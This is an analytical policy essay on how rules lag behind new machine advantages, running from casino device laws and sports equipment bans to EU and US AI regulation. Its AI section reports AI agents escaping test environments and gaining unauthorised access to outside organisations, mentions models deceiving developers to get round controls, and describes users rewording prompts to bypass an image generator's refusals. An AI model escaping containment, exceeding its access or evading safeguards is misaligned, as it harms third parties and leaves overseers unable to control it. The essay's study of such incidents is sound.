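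A game's purpose explains less about the casino bans. A computer that predicts where the ball will land does defeat the point of roulette, which is a game of chance. But blackjack rewards calculation, and Nevada's courts let players calculate in their heads, so the ban on computers in blackjack makes more sense as protection for the casinos' income than for the game's purpose.

Finally, rule-makers were more lenient when many people had already bought the device. World Athletics set a limit that the Vaporfly, on sale since 2017, could meet, and FINA considered manufacturers' inventories before it approved doubtful suits in June 2009. Tennis officials had little investment of this kind to protect. But in swimming, prior investment can at most have delayed the ban, because FINA's members soon voted to outlaw suits that companies were still selling.

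A dozen cases are too few to rank these four factors. Even if each factor had only two possible values, there would be 16 combinations, more than the number of cases. Some factors are also correlated. For example, devices that are easy to see may attract a rule before many people have bought them. Comparing the cases can rule out simple claims, such as that rule-makers never ban what they cannot easily detect, but it cannot show how much each factor contributed.

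### What the famous cases leave out

Leaving out unfinished cases makes rule-makers look faster than they are, and the American device laws show by how much. Schnell-Davis's table gives dates for laws in 14 states and territories, though his text counts 13. For the 12 other than Nevada and New Jersey, the median delay was 11 years, counting from 1985, when Nevada's law alerted every other legislature to the issue. Iowa took four years, Illinois five and Ohio 27.

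But another 26 states had legal gambling and no device law in 2012. Only 12 of the 38 places had acted within 27 years, so the true median is longer than that and was still unknown in 2012. Some of the 26 had only casinos run by Native American tribes, where a state legislature may have less say. Excluding all places with only tribal casinos leaves 24, of which 11 had acted, still fewer than half. Starting the clock in 1985 overstates the wait in states that allowed casinos later, though.

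Secret use makes delays look shorter than they were, because the first recorded use may come long after the actual first use. Thorp mentions several hidden roulette projects, including one called Romeo, that reportedly won substantial sums. Schnell-Davis describes a team that used computers against video poker machines in the early 1990s, reportedly won about $1 million, and stopped after three years without an arrest. The team had adjusted its device to avoid the biggest jackpots and win smaller amounts that drew less suspicion. Many users of Taft's blackjack computers also preferred to stay anonymous. If some devices remain undiscovered, no list includes them and their delays are still growing.

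Missing records of quick, quiet solutions bias the estimate the other way, making the typical delay look longer than it was. A casino that closed betting early, or a club that told a member to put a gadget away, left no lawsuit or law review article behind. These gaps also make formal bans look more common than they were, since nobody writes the history of a device that everyone accepted without argument.

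Fame can bias the estimate in either direction. Nevada's 24 years make a good story partly because that is such a long time, so slow cases may be overrepresented. But the spaghetti racket became famous through a public upset that also hurried the federation into acting, which favours fast cases. Nobody has a complete list of machine advantages, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

Delays are safest to compare when counted from the date officials first learned of a machine advantage, since any secret use before then doesn't affect them. But a regulator that regularly inspects players or equipment will learn of an advantage sooner than one that waits for complaints, and may then appear slower to act only because its delay is counted from an earlier date.

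## Can a rule be worded to cover machines that do not yet exist?

Most of these delays would be shorter if rule-makers could write the rule before anyone built the machine. They could write a precise rule that states exactly what it bans, such as athletics' 40-millimetre limit on the sole thickness of road shoes. Or they could write a general clause that sets a broad standard, such as swimming's ban on devices that aid speed, and leave officials or judges to decide its meaning case by case.

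### When is precision worth paying for?

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the law professor Louis Kaplow distinguished precise rules from general clauses by when somebody decides what the law requires. The rule-maker decides what a precise rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a general clause requires afterwards. A precise rule therefore takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the conduct in advance. A general clause takes more work to apply, because people have to guess how a court will read it, or pay a lawyer to guess, and the court then has to decide what it requires.

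The better choice depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a precise rule costs $200,000 to research and write, and each case under it costs $5,000 to settle. A general clause costs $50,000 to write and $20,000 per case. After *n* cases, the totals are

200,000 + 5,000*n* for the precise rule, and
50,000 + 20,000*n* for the general clause.

The two cost the same at ten cases, and beyond that the precise rule is cheaper. A "case" here includes a casino asking its lawyer a question, even if the matter never goes to court.

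Nobody knows how often a rule about a machine that doesn't exist yet would apply, and it may never apply. A legislature that drafts a precise rule in advance may also describe the wrong machine. Kaplow's analysis therefore favours a general clause while a machine is unknown or rare, and a precise rule once it becomes common. The use of general clauses is limited, though, because people follow a rule more readily when they can easily find out what it requires, and because criminal law needs to give fair notice. A general clause also achieves little if the people who apply it read it narrowly, as swimming's federation did when it decided that a swimsuit was not a device.

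Kaplow also separated the timing of a decision from the amount of detail in it. A rule-maker can settle a question in advance with a short, sweeping rule that also covers harmless conduct. Drafters who want to cover future machines are likely to choose sweeping words, as Nevada's drafters did.

### Four wordings and four players

New Jersey and Nevada wrote four different rules against predictive devices between 1983 and 2011. Schnell-Davis compares their texts.

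New Jersey's 1983 regulation covered "any calculator, computer, or other electronic, electrical or mechanical device" that a person used at a table game, alone or with others. Nevada's 1985 statute shortened the list to "any device" and applied to any person "at a licensed gaming establishment".

New Jersey's 1991 statute went back to listing types of machine, but also required that the machine be designed, built or programmed specifically to gain an advantage at a casino game. The offence had to happen "in playing a game" and included helping someone else use the machine. Nevada's 2011 revision borrowed most of this, added machines altered for that purpose, kept the state's four examples of forbidden uses, and defined "advantage".

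Four blackjack players show where these wordings differ. The first has a computer in his shoe. The second writes down the dealt cards with a pencil. The third practises with a card-counting app in the casino's coffee shop and switches off her phone before she plays. The fourth reads the cards over the telephone to a friend in another building, whose computer works out the best play.

| Text | Shoe computer | Pencilled record | App at breakfast | Helper outside |
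|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey 1983 | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Nevada 1985 | Covered | Literally covered | Literally covered | Probably not covered |
| New Jersey 1991 | Covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Nevada 2011 | Covered, unless the definition of "advantage" exempts it | Not covered | Arguably covered, with the same doubt | Covered, with the same doubt |

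The pencil was a problem only for Nevada's 1985 law. In 1987 the state's gaming commission tried to fix this by permitting handwritten records of baccarat cards and roulette results, and the use of a casino's own records at faro, an old card game. But a list of permitted notes implies that other notes are forbidden, even though casinos themselves hand out pencils to keno players. Officials avoided this absurd result by ignoring the law's literal text, and Schnell-Davis found no sign that anyone had ever been prosecuted for writing things down.

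The outcome of the breakfast example depends on a few words about time and place. Under the 1985 law, a player who practised in the casino's coffee shop was using a device at a gaming establishment to analyse her strategy, but a player who practised at home was not. The 2011 revision required the game, rather than the player, to be at a gaming establishment, so read literally it could cover even practice at home. Schnell-Davis doubts that a court would convict anyone for this, because no ordinary person would expect practice to be a crime.

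New Jersey's phrase "in playing a game" protects people who practise, but it could also have protected Ron Harris, the engineer whose program predicted keno draws in Atlantic City from earlier draws. If he had switched off the computer before his accomplice filled in the betting slips, he could have argued that nobody had used it in playing the winning game. Schnell-Davis's model law closes this gap by treating a series of related games as a single game.

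The 1985 wording did not cover the outside helper because the person using the computer was not in a casino. Ordinary accomplice law might not have helped, since an accomplice has to assist in an offence and it was doubtful that anyone had committed one. New Jersey's 1983 regulation was more careful about helpers, but it did not cover Harris's keno scheme because it applied only to table games.

The word "device" lasted better. In 2009 Nevada's Gaming Control Board learned of a card-counting app for the iPhone with a "stealth mode" that let a player work it by touch inside a pocket. The board warned casinos that using the app, or carrying it intending to use it, broke existing law. The statute was 24 years old and aimed at computers that cost about $3,000 and were strapped to the body, but it covered the $19.99 app without an amendment.

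### *Sheriff v. Anderson*

The main court test of "any device", the Supreme Court of Nevada's *Sheriff, Clark County, Nev. v. Anderson* (1987), involved a machine that the legislators had in mind. Philip Anderson was playing blackjack at the Westward Ho casino when a surveillance technician noticed that his toes moved as certain cards appeared. Anderson admitted that he was using a hidden computer. He had cut away his socks so that his bare toes could work switches in his shoes. Four toe movements stood for 1, 2, 4 and 8, so he could enter a queen, which is worth ten, as 8 + 2. He wore the computer on his calf, with inflated balloons to keep it from burning him.

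The court rejected Anderson's claim that the law was too vague. It relied on a US Supreme Court ruling that a person whose conduct a law clearly forbids cannot challenge the law as vague when applied to other people. The court therefore didn't need to decide whether a pencil was a device.

The decision made part of a broad, uncertain law almost precise, because after 1987 nobody could claim that a hidden computer might be legal. But broad wording also leaves doubtful cases, which the courts may never settle because prosecutors tend to bring clear ones. Casinos ran into some of these doubtful cases when they began to use computers themselves.

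### Casinos caught by their own law

Nevada's 1985 statute applied to "any person", which included casinos. In the early 1990s, casinos began using software that recorded the cards in a blackjack game and identified likely card counters. The software kept track of cards and analysed strategy, and the statute literally prohibited both. Everyone assumed the software was legal because staff could not enter the cards fast enough to affect a game in progress. According to Schnell-Davis, even security cameras technically violated the statute, although another regulation required casinos to have them.

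Later systems read the cards as the dealer dealt them. This helped casinos catch cheats, such as baccarat players who slipped extra cards into the game. It also made "preferential shuffling" easier, in which the dealer reshuffles whenever the remaining cards favour the players. Suppose the house has an edge of 1.5% in half of all rounds and the players have an edge of 0.5% in the other half. The house's average edge is then

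(1.5% − 0.5%) / 2 = 0.5%.

If the dealer replaces every favourable round with one from a fresh deck, where the house's edge is the usual 0.5%, the average becomes

(1.5% + 0.5%) / 2 = 1%.

The house's edge doubles, and players who have never counted a card pay for it too.

In October 2004 a player named John Allen sued the Eldorado casino under the device law. He alleged that it had used MindPlay, a system that tracked cards and bets at the table, to count cards against him and signal the dealer when to shuffle. He also sued MindPlay's manufacturer, Bally Gaming, and the Gaming Control Board, which he accused of failing to enforce the law. Bally replied that nobody could use MindPlay that way. The judge dismissed the suit as meritless in May 2005, and Allen did not appeal.

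Schnell-Davis thinks computer-aided preferential shuffling breaks every device law, so the suit probably failed on its facts, not because casinos were exempt. The suit left people arguing about what casinos could do, with casinos calling the law too strict and players calling it too lenient.

The opposite problem arose in 2010 with Dealer Bluff Six Card Poker, in which the dealer and the players each made their best five-card hand from six cards. The dealer bet first and sometimes bluffed. In an earlier version, human dealers had decided when to bluff, but they could be predictable, give themselves away or conspire with a player. The manufacturer, Shuffle Master, therefore added a machine that read the dealer's cards and determined how much the dealer bet. Regulators agreed that the game was fair and that the machine might make it fairer, but the statute seemed to prohibit exactly this kind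 of machine.

The gaming commission had treated the statute as a general clause against unfair advantages. A board member agreed that this was the intent but said "it is not written that way". The state attorney general's office instead treated the statute as a sweeping rule, advising that its words were unambiguous and that regulators had to follow them whatever the legislature had intended.

The statute made an exception for any device that the commission permitted. But the commission was reluctant to use that power to allow something the legislature had made a crime. One official said it should do so "very, very, very sparingly". The commission approved the game conditionally and required Shuffle Master to modify and resubmit it.

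This history fits Kaplow's analysis reasonably well. "Any device" was easy to draft in 1985, when Nevada needed a law quickly and had one main type of machine in mind. As casinos and manufacturers used more computers, they had to ask more often what the words meant, and a clearer law became worth the effort of writing it.

### How "advantage" brought back the old gap

According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Judiciary* (2011), Mark Lipparelli, chairman of the Gaming Control Board, told senators in March 2011 that people disagreed about whether the law applied to casinos. He said inventors might take it as a warning not to create new games. He believed the law was meant only to catch cheaters, but that its wording, "any person", included casinos.

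The revision was meant to separate fair machines from unfair ones. It defined an advantage as a benefit a participant obtains through information or knowledge "not made available as part of the game" in the form regulators had approved.

Schnell-Davis argues that this wording, read literally, made blackjack computers legal again. A basic blackjack computer uses only the values of the cards dealt, which are part of the game, so its user gains no "advantage" as the law defines it. A roulette computer arguably passes the same test, because anyone at the table can see the ball. A computer that follows cards through a shuffle might still be illegal, because it also uses information from outside the game.

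One reply is that the computer's answer is itself "knowledge" that other players don't have. Schnell-Davis responds that card counters also reach conclusions that other players don't, but courts accepted counting because it relies on open information. A better reply is that the same statute listed a device that "keeps track of cards played" as an example of what it banned, and courts usually avoid a reading that makes part of a statute pointless. Schnell-Davis agrees that a court would probably reject the literal reading, but worries that no clear alternative would remain and that a judge might strike down the law as vague.

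The definition was a poor fit because it depended on where the information came from. That test can identify a player who peeks at a hidden card, but users of predictive devices had always worked from open information. The legislature defined "advantage" without mentioning how a machine processed information, and so came close to restoring the gap it had closed in 1985.

A judge in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, later upheld the definition but suggested it was a little too vague. The board asked the legislature to delete it. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee on Judiciary* (2013), a deputy public defender, Chris Frey, objected that the way to cure vagueness is to keep specific language in a statute, not remove it. That is often true, but this definition specified the wrong thing. Both houses approved the deletion without a dissenting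 vote, and it took effect on 1 June 2013, about two years after the governor signed the revision.

Deleting the definition did not settle what counted as an unfair advantage. At the same hearing, a legislator asked whether it was illegal to have a strategy on a smartphone or a piece of paper. The board's new chairman, A. G. Burnett, said it was not, and that an advantage was fine if everyone had access to it, an idea close to the one the legislature was about to delete.

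### The current wording, phones and smart glasses

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 10* (2013) also extended the law to "any software or hardware, or any combination thereof", and to games that a licensed company or its affiliate offers outside a casino building. Nevada was preparing for online gambling, which the phrase "in a licensed gaming establishment" did not clearly cover. Again, the law's wording about place had become outdated before the word "device" did. The 2013 wording was still in force in April 2026, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 465* (2026).

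The current law clearly covers a shoe computer and a helper outside the building, and it does not cover a pencil. Whether it covers the breakfast app is still arguable, because the text doesn't require that the machine be used during the game for the law to apply.

The mention of software matters for devices such as smart glasses, which can carry a camera and a small display. Under the 1985 wording, even ordinary glasses were arguably a device that helped their wearer keep track of cards. Later laws avoid that result by basing the ban on what a machine is designed to do. Manufacturers design smart glasses for general use, so the glasses alone would probably fall outside the ban. An app that counted cards through their camera would be banned, because the law now covers software programmed to gain an advantage.

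Proving a violation is harder than wording a rule to cover it. In 2012 Schnell-Davis imagined a player who sends video from a phone camera to a distant computer and hears its advice through a wireless hearing aid. Casino staff who searched the player would find an ordinary phone and hearing aid. The 2013 wording probably covers the whole arrangement as a "combination", but prosecutors would still need evidence of what the distant computer was doing.

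Broad wording also covers careless people. A tourist might try a counting app for fun without knowing that a first offence in Nevada is a felony. Schnell-Davis proposes making a first offence with small stakes a misdemeanour. New Jersey requires casinos to post a notice of the ban and its penalties. This costs little and may help if players read it.

He also advises against covering machines that nobody has built. His model law lists computerised, electronic, electrical, mechanical and optical devices and deliberately leaves out speculative categories such as biological ones. If a new threat appears, the legislature can amend the list. This protects people from prosecution under words whose meaning nobody has considered, but it also means waiting for each amendment, and in Nevada such waits have lasted years.

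New Jersey's 1991 statute is the best case for his approach. By 2012 it had attracted no legal challenge and little criticism, and the legislature's only major change had been to raise the penalties. But a law that prosecutors rarely use will also attract few challenges, and Schnell-Davis does not say how often they used this one.

### Approval lists

An approval list bans everything that an examiner has not approved, so it does not have to describe future machines. Kaplow distinguishes precise rules, whose content officials define before people act, from general clauses, whose content they define afterwards. With an approval list, officials decide after someone has invented a machine but before anyone may use it, so they can examine the machine itself.

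Regulators reviewing an existing machine can also write conditions to fit it. In May 2005, the month Allen's suit ended, the Gaming Control Board approved MindPlay on condition that nobody could see its count of the cards until eight hands later. Casinos could still study the results, but the count would arrive too late to guide the shuffle. The legislators of 1985 could hardly have written that condition, because they had no such system to review.

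An approval list works for equipment that somebody has to submit openly, such as a slot machine or a racing suit. A player with a hidden computer will not submit it, so rule-makers also need a ban and a way to catch people who ignore both the list and the ban.

It also needs definitions, because officials have to know which machines to examine and how closely. Nevada examines games and slot machines more thoroughly than "associated equipment", a category that included MindPlay even though the system could read every card. Burnett told legislators in 2013 that betting kiosks belonged in the same category because they had no random number generator and only helped people place bets. A machine classed as associated equipment is examined less thoroughly even if it could do as much harm.

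Approval takes time. The commission conditionally approved Dealer Bluff on 20 May 2010, 11 weeks after the game went before the board. The two bodies had to consider it separately, and Dickinson Wright's *Gaming & Hospitality Newsletter* describes a later proposal to remove the commission's step for new games. Nevada has also moved some of the work to private laboratories. By 2013, the board's own laboratory took about five days to certify gambling equipment after a private laboratory had tested it. The state has been less willing to let companies proceed without full approval. Vixio's *Nevada Legislature Approves Key Revisions To Gaming Regulations* reports that legislators left out a controversial plan to let manufacturers deploy devices under a temporary registration.

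An invented example shows what the delay can cost. Suppose companies submit 100 machines a year. Five would each do $1 million of harm, and the other 95 would each bring the public $20,000 of benefit a month. If an examination takes three months and catches four of the five harmful machines, it prevents $4 million of harm. It also postpones benefits worth

95 × 3 × $20,000 = $5.7 million.

The list does more harm than good. But if the examination takes two months, the cost of delay falls to $3.8 million and the list is barely worthwhile. These figures exclude the cost of the examination.

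The outcome depends on the examiners' test. If they cannot detect the harmful machines and approve all 100, they impose the delay without preventing any harm. If they reject every machine they are unsure about, they may lose most of the useful ones too. In 2009, swimming's federation could not reliably measure whether a suit trapped air, and it gave the manufacturers the benefit of the doubt. An approval list puts the burden of proof on the maker of a new machine only if the examiners refuse machines when the evidence is unclear.

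## How have rule-makers responded to unexpected AI capabilities so far?

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with a list of banned practices. The list left out "nudification" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude, although anyone could buy one as early as 2019. The EU's ban on them took effect in December 2026.

No rule named what nudification tools did, or what an AI agent did when it broke out of a test environment and reached other people's computers. It therefore makes sense to count the delays in these cases in the same way as for casinos and swimsuits, although they are not strictly machine advantages, since nobody was competing. The case of HAWK, a cryptographic scheme, is closer to the older ones, because an AI model gave one side an edge in a contest.

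### From DeepNude to Grok

DeepNude, one of the first nudification apps, launched in March 2019, according to The Next Web's *This repulsive app generates nudes from photos of clothed women* (2019). It was free to download, and users could pay $50 to remove the large watermark from the pictures. On 26 June, Cole (2019) described the app for the technology site Motherboard in *This Horrifying App Undresses a Photo of Any Woman*. Its creators withdrew it the next day. They wrote that "the probability that people will misuse it is too high", according to the BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*.

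This voluntary restraint removed only one product. DeepNude worked offline, so people who had already downloaded it could keep using it, and other developers offered similar tools. The analysis company Graphika estimated that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023 alone (Murphy, 2023, *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring*).

EU law already covered parts of the AI nudification problem, as *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains. The Digital Services Act obliges online platforms to remove illegal content once they know about it, and the largest platforms must also assess the risks of new features before launching them. It does not cover separate apps that only make the images. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes, but labels don't stop people from making them.

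In May 2024 the EU also adopted a directive on violence against women, which from 2027 will make it a crime throughout the Union to produce such images and then publish them. The directive targets people who spread the images, not companies that sell the tools. EU legislators therefore knew about the images at least two and a half years before the ban on the tools took effect, and chose to act against publication first.

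In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, gained a picture-editing feature. Users made and shared many sexualised images of women and girls. Regulators almost immediately opened investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and data protection law. These older laws fit X much better than bunco steering had fit the blackjack players, because X, as a platform, had a duty to assess the feature's risks. But investigations of X could not cover the standalone apps.

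After the Grok scandal, both the European Parliament and the member states' governments moved to add a ban on nudification to a bill that was already pending. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the bill, called the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025 to make the AI Act easier for companies to follow. Among the governments, France and Spain pressed for the ban, with support from Germany and Slovakia, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council includes ban on AI*. Michael McNamara, one of the members of Parliament in charge of the bill, said there was a perceived gap in the law and that "the Omnibus was seen as an opportunity to address that" (Euronews, 2026).

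The two sides reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the regulation is dated 8 July. The ban began to apply on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The delay is about seven years and eight months from DeepNude's launch, but only 11 months from the Grok scandal. Having a bill already open probably saved a good deal of time. The Omnibus took eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the AI Act took more than three years.

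### What the EU banned

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies its ban differently to suppliers and users. A supplier may not offer a system intended to produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also may not offer a general-purpose image system if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. Such measures include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse requests, and filtering its output. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of producing such material, not by producing it accidentally.

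Suppose a company's image generator refuses to undress real people, but users find a simple rewording that always gets around the refusal. The company is probably in breach if it hears of this and does nothing, but probably not if its safeguards were as good as any in the industry and it fixes the flaw promptly. The ban defines the forbidden images precisely but sets a general standard for safeguards. Seck and Maier had complained in March that the drafts gave too little detail on which safeguards would be enough. The final text adds examples and a comparison with the state of the art, but no numerical test.

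The ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexual activity. Many of the Grok images that prompted it showed women in bikinis, and Seck and Maier pointed out that these would not necessarily be covered. The final wording excludes partly nude pictures that do not reveal intimate parts, so some of the Grok images remain legal, at least under the AI Act.

Breaking the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). But on the afternoon of 2 December, nine of the ten most popular sites were still online in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online*, 2026). The ten had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation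 did the count for Green members of the European Parliament. Lena Schilling, one of those members, said that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras".

A check on the first day cannot show whether the ban will work, since no regulator could have finished a case by then. The Commission had already sent formal questions to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep nudification tools from spreading. Starting with those companies is sensible because they can cut a tool off from its customers even if its owner ignores the EU.

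Downloadable models may be harder to control. The research group AI Forensics audited small apps that users had put on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and found that only 3% moderated their output, although the platform's rules prohibit non-consensual sexual images. The Next Web concludes that bans target the consumer app while the underlying model stays available. The EU's text is somewhat broader, because it also covers general systems without adequate safeguards. But when a regulator closes one app, another developer can still build a new one on the same model.

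### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Its competitor Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026) reports both accounts in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

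The EU already had a rule that might apply. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, did not get its full powers to investigate until 2 August 2026. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists in the meantime. The office therefore did not yet have its full powers when OpenAI made its disclosure in July 2026.

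Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. Five days later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in a speech that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

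On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies. If the investigations opened in December, they would begin about five months after OpenAI's disclosure. They would not end the delay as measured for the older cases, because an investigation applies existing law and leads to a finding or a fine. No new rule on escaped agents is in force.

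The companies' best defence is the Act's exemption for research. The amended text, published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), covers providers "placing on the market" a general-purpose model in the Union and exempts research and testing before that point. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover either incident, since both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

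The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition seems not to cover a model loose on the internet in these cases, because neither company intended its model to leave the laboratory.

A literal reading therefore favours the companies. Fuller's method of asking what a rule is for gives more support to the Commission. It makes sense to exempt tests from most duties while they put only the laboratory at risk, but that reason no longer applies once a model enters a stranger's computer. Even so, a court might hesitate to impose a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover based on the exemption's purpose when its wording supports the companies.

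Older criminal laws are hard to apply to these cases. Hacking is a crime in most countries, but usually only if a person intended to break in. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody at the company intended the access, and so far the companies have described it as accidental. The organisations that lost data or time could still sue for negligence.

### HAWK's withdrawal

A digital signature lets the recipient of a message check who sent it and whether anyone has altered it. Quantum computers may one day be able to forge the signatures now in common use, so the US standards agency NIST runs an open competition to find replacements. Teams submit schemes, and anyone may try to break them. HAWK, a scheme designed by an international team that included researchers from Leiden University, survived two rounds and was among the candidates for the third in May 2026.

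On 28 July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the company's researchers had found with their model Claude Mythos Preview. To recover a HAWK key, an attacker has to find unusually short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The standard method processes the lattice in blocks, and its cost grows exponentially with the block size. HAWK's designers confirmed that the new attack roughly halves the block size required, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. If the cost for block size *b* is 2^(*cb*), where *c* is a constant, then halving *b* gives

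2^(*cb*/2) = √(2^(*cb*)).

The attacker therefore needs only the square root of the original number of steps. A key that once took 2^128 steps to break (about 3 × 10^38) would take 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19). The first number is far beyond any computer, but a rich and patient attacker could probably manage the second.

A cryptographer confirmed the result within about five hours of the announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about 17 hours, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Qtonic Quantum cautions that the 17 hours are only the time between two public messages. Anthropic's announcement thanked HAWK's designers for helping to verify the attack, so they had known about it for longer.

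The competition could respond without a new rule because its purpose was already settled. NIST wants schemes that nobody can break, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a program finds the flaw. In the same year, Quang Dao of Carnegie Mellon University refuted a separate security claim in HAWK's specification in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (2026), and the competition treated his paper as a contribution too. A chess federation, by contrast, has to decide whether an engine's moves count before it can respond.

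It also helped that other cryptographers can check an attack without knowing how its author found it, whereas swimming's federation never had a reliable test for trapped air. And no company had put HAWK into use, so there were no customers to protect or stocks to write off. The competition still suffered a loss, because HAWK was its only remaining lattice-based scheme.

Wetmore (2026), writing for the security company Entrust in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, took the episode as proof that the evaluation process works. That is fair about the response to the flaw, but two rounds of expert review had missed it, and the process then depended on the finder's decision to publish. A criminal or spy with an equally good model would have had good reason to keep quiet and wait until HAWK was protecting something valuable.

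The table measures the three cases from the same starting events as the older ones.

| Case | First use | Public disclosure | Official notice | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudification tools, EU | March 2019 (7 years 8 months) | June 2019 (7 years 5 months) | By May 2024 (2½ years or more) | Probably the Grok images, from December 2025 (11 months) | Ban in force 2 December 2026 |
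| Escaped agents, EU | By summer 2026 | July 2026 for OpenAI | By October 2026 | None yet | Unfinished |
| Attack on HAWK | By July 2026 | 28 July 2026 (17 hours) | 28 July 2026 (17 hours) | Anthropic's announcement (17 hours) | Designers withdrew the scheme, no new rule |

### Laws that name no single capability

Legislators have also written laws that require the developers of the most powerful models to look for dangers and report accidents. These laws do not depend on guessing what the next model will do.

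The EU has the widest powers. Under the AI Act, developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the provider to restrict it, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It is less clear whether the Commission could stop a company from running an unreleased model in its own laboratory.

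California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. The law gives no official the power to stop a model, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

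New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The reports go to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The legislature's original bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and the final law does not include that prohibition.

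Illinois's SB 315 also applies from the start of 2027. Its main addition is a mandatory annual audit by an independent firm, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls this the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own framework, which is hard for a government office to do from the company's reports alone. But a company can release a model without waiting for an audit.

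### Which cases would they have caught?

These laws would have done little about nudification. California's law covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Sexual images fall outside that definition no matter how many people they harm, and most nudification companies are far too small for the law to cover. The EU's code of practice mentions such images as a risk for developers of the most advanced models to consider. Seck and Maier objected that the code lets each developer decide whether to assess that risk, which they called "far from desirable".

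A duty to report would not have sped up the ban on nudification tools much, because such a duty helps officials learn of a danger sooner, and anyone could already read about DeepNude in June 2019.

The escaped agents fit the laws much more closely, but it is still unclear whether the laws cover them. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force that summer. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, but the reported breaches affected computers. Cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could probably have concluded that the 15-day reporting requirement did not apply.

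California's law clearly covers models that a developer uses only internally, but it requires developers to report an incident only if the harm is very serious. The EU's code has a deadline for cybersecurity breaches that fits the two incidents well, but the research exemption may exclude them from the Act entirely. A law that combined California's coverage of internal use with the EU's lower threshold would have covered both incidents.

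None of the laws would have required a report about HAWK, because nothing went wrong. The public learned of the attack because Anthropic chose to publish it. A developer should include the discovery of such an attack in its assessment of the risk from cyberattacks, because it is evidence of what a model can do.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

Companies and some legislators say that the EU's law is too demanding. The Omnibus regulation states that the AI Act had produced "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", mainly because technical standards were late. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Arba Kokalari, who shared responsibility for the bill with McNamara, said in *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the vote, that "we are pressing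 the pause button on the AI Act". The vote that delayed these general duties also added a specific ban.

California's SB 1047 would have required AI developers to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that it applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks, and that it might give the public a false sense of security by ignoring smaller models. SB 53, a weaker bill he signed a year later, contains neither requirement.

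Critics on the other side can point to how small the penalties are. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million, and it is negligible for the largest companies. The EU's maximum of 3% is at least 15 times as much, but a high maximum matters only if the regulator can prove a breach. Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had about 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety, before its new powers took effect.

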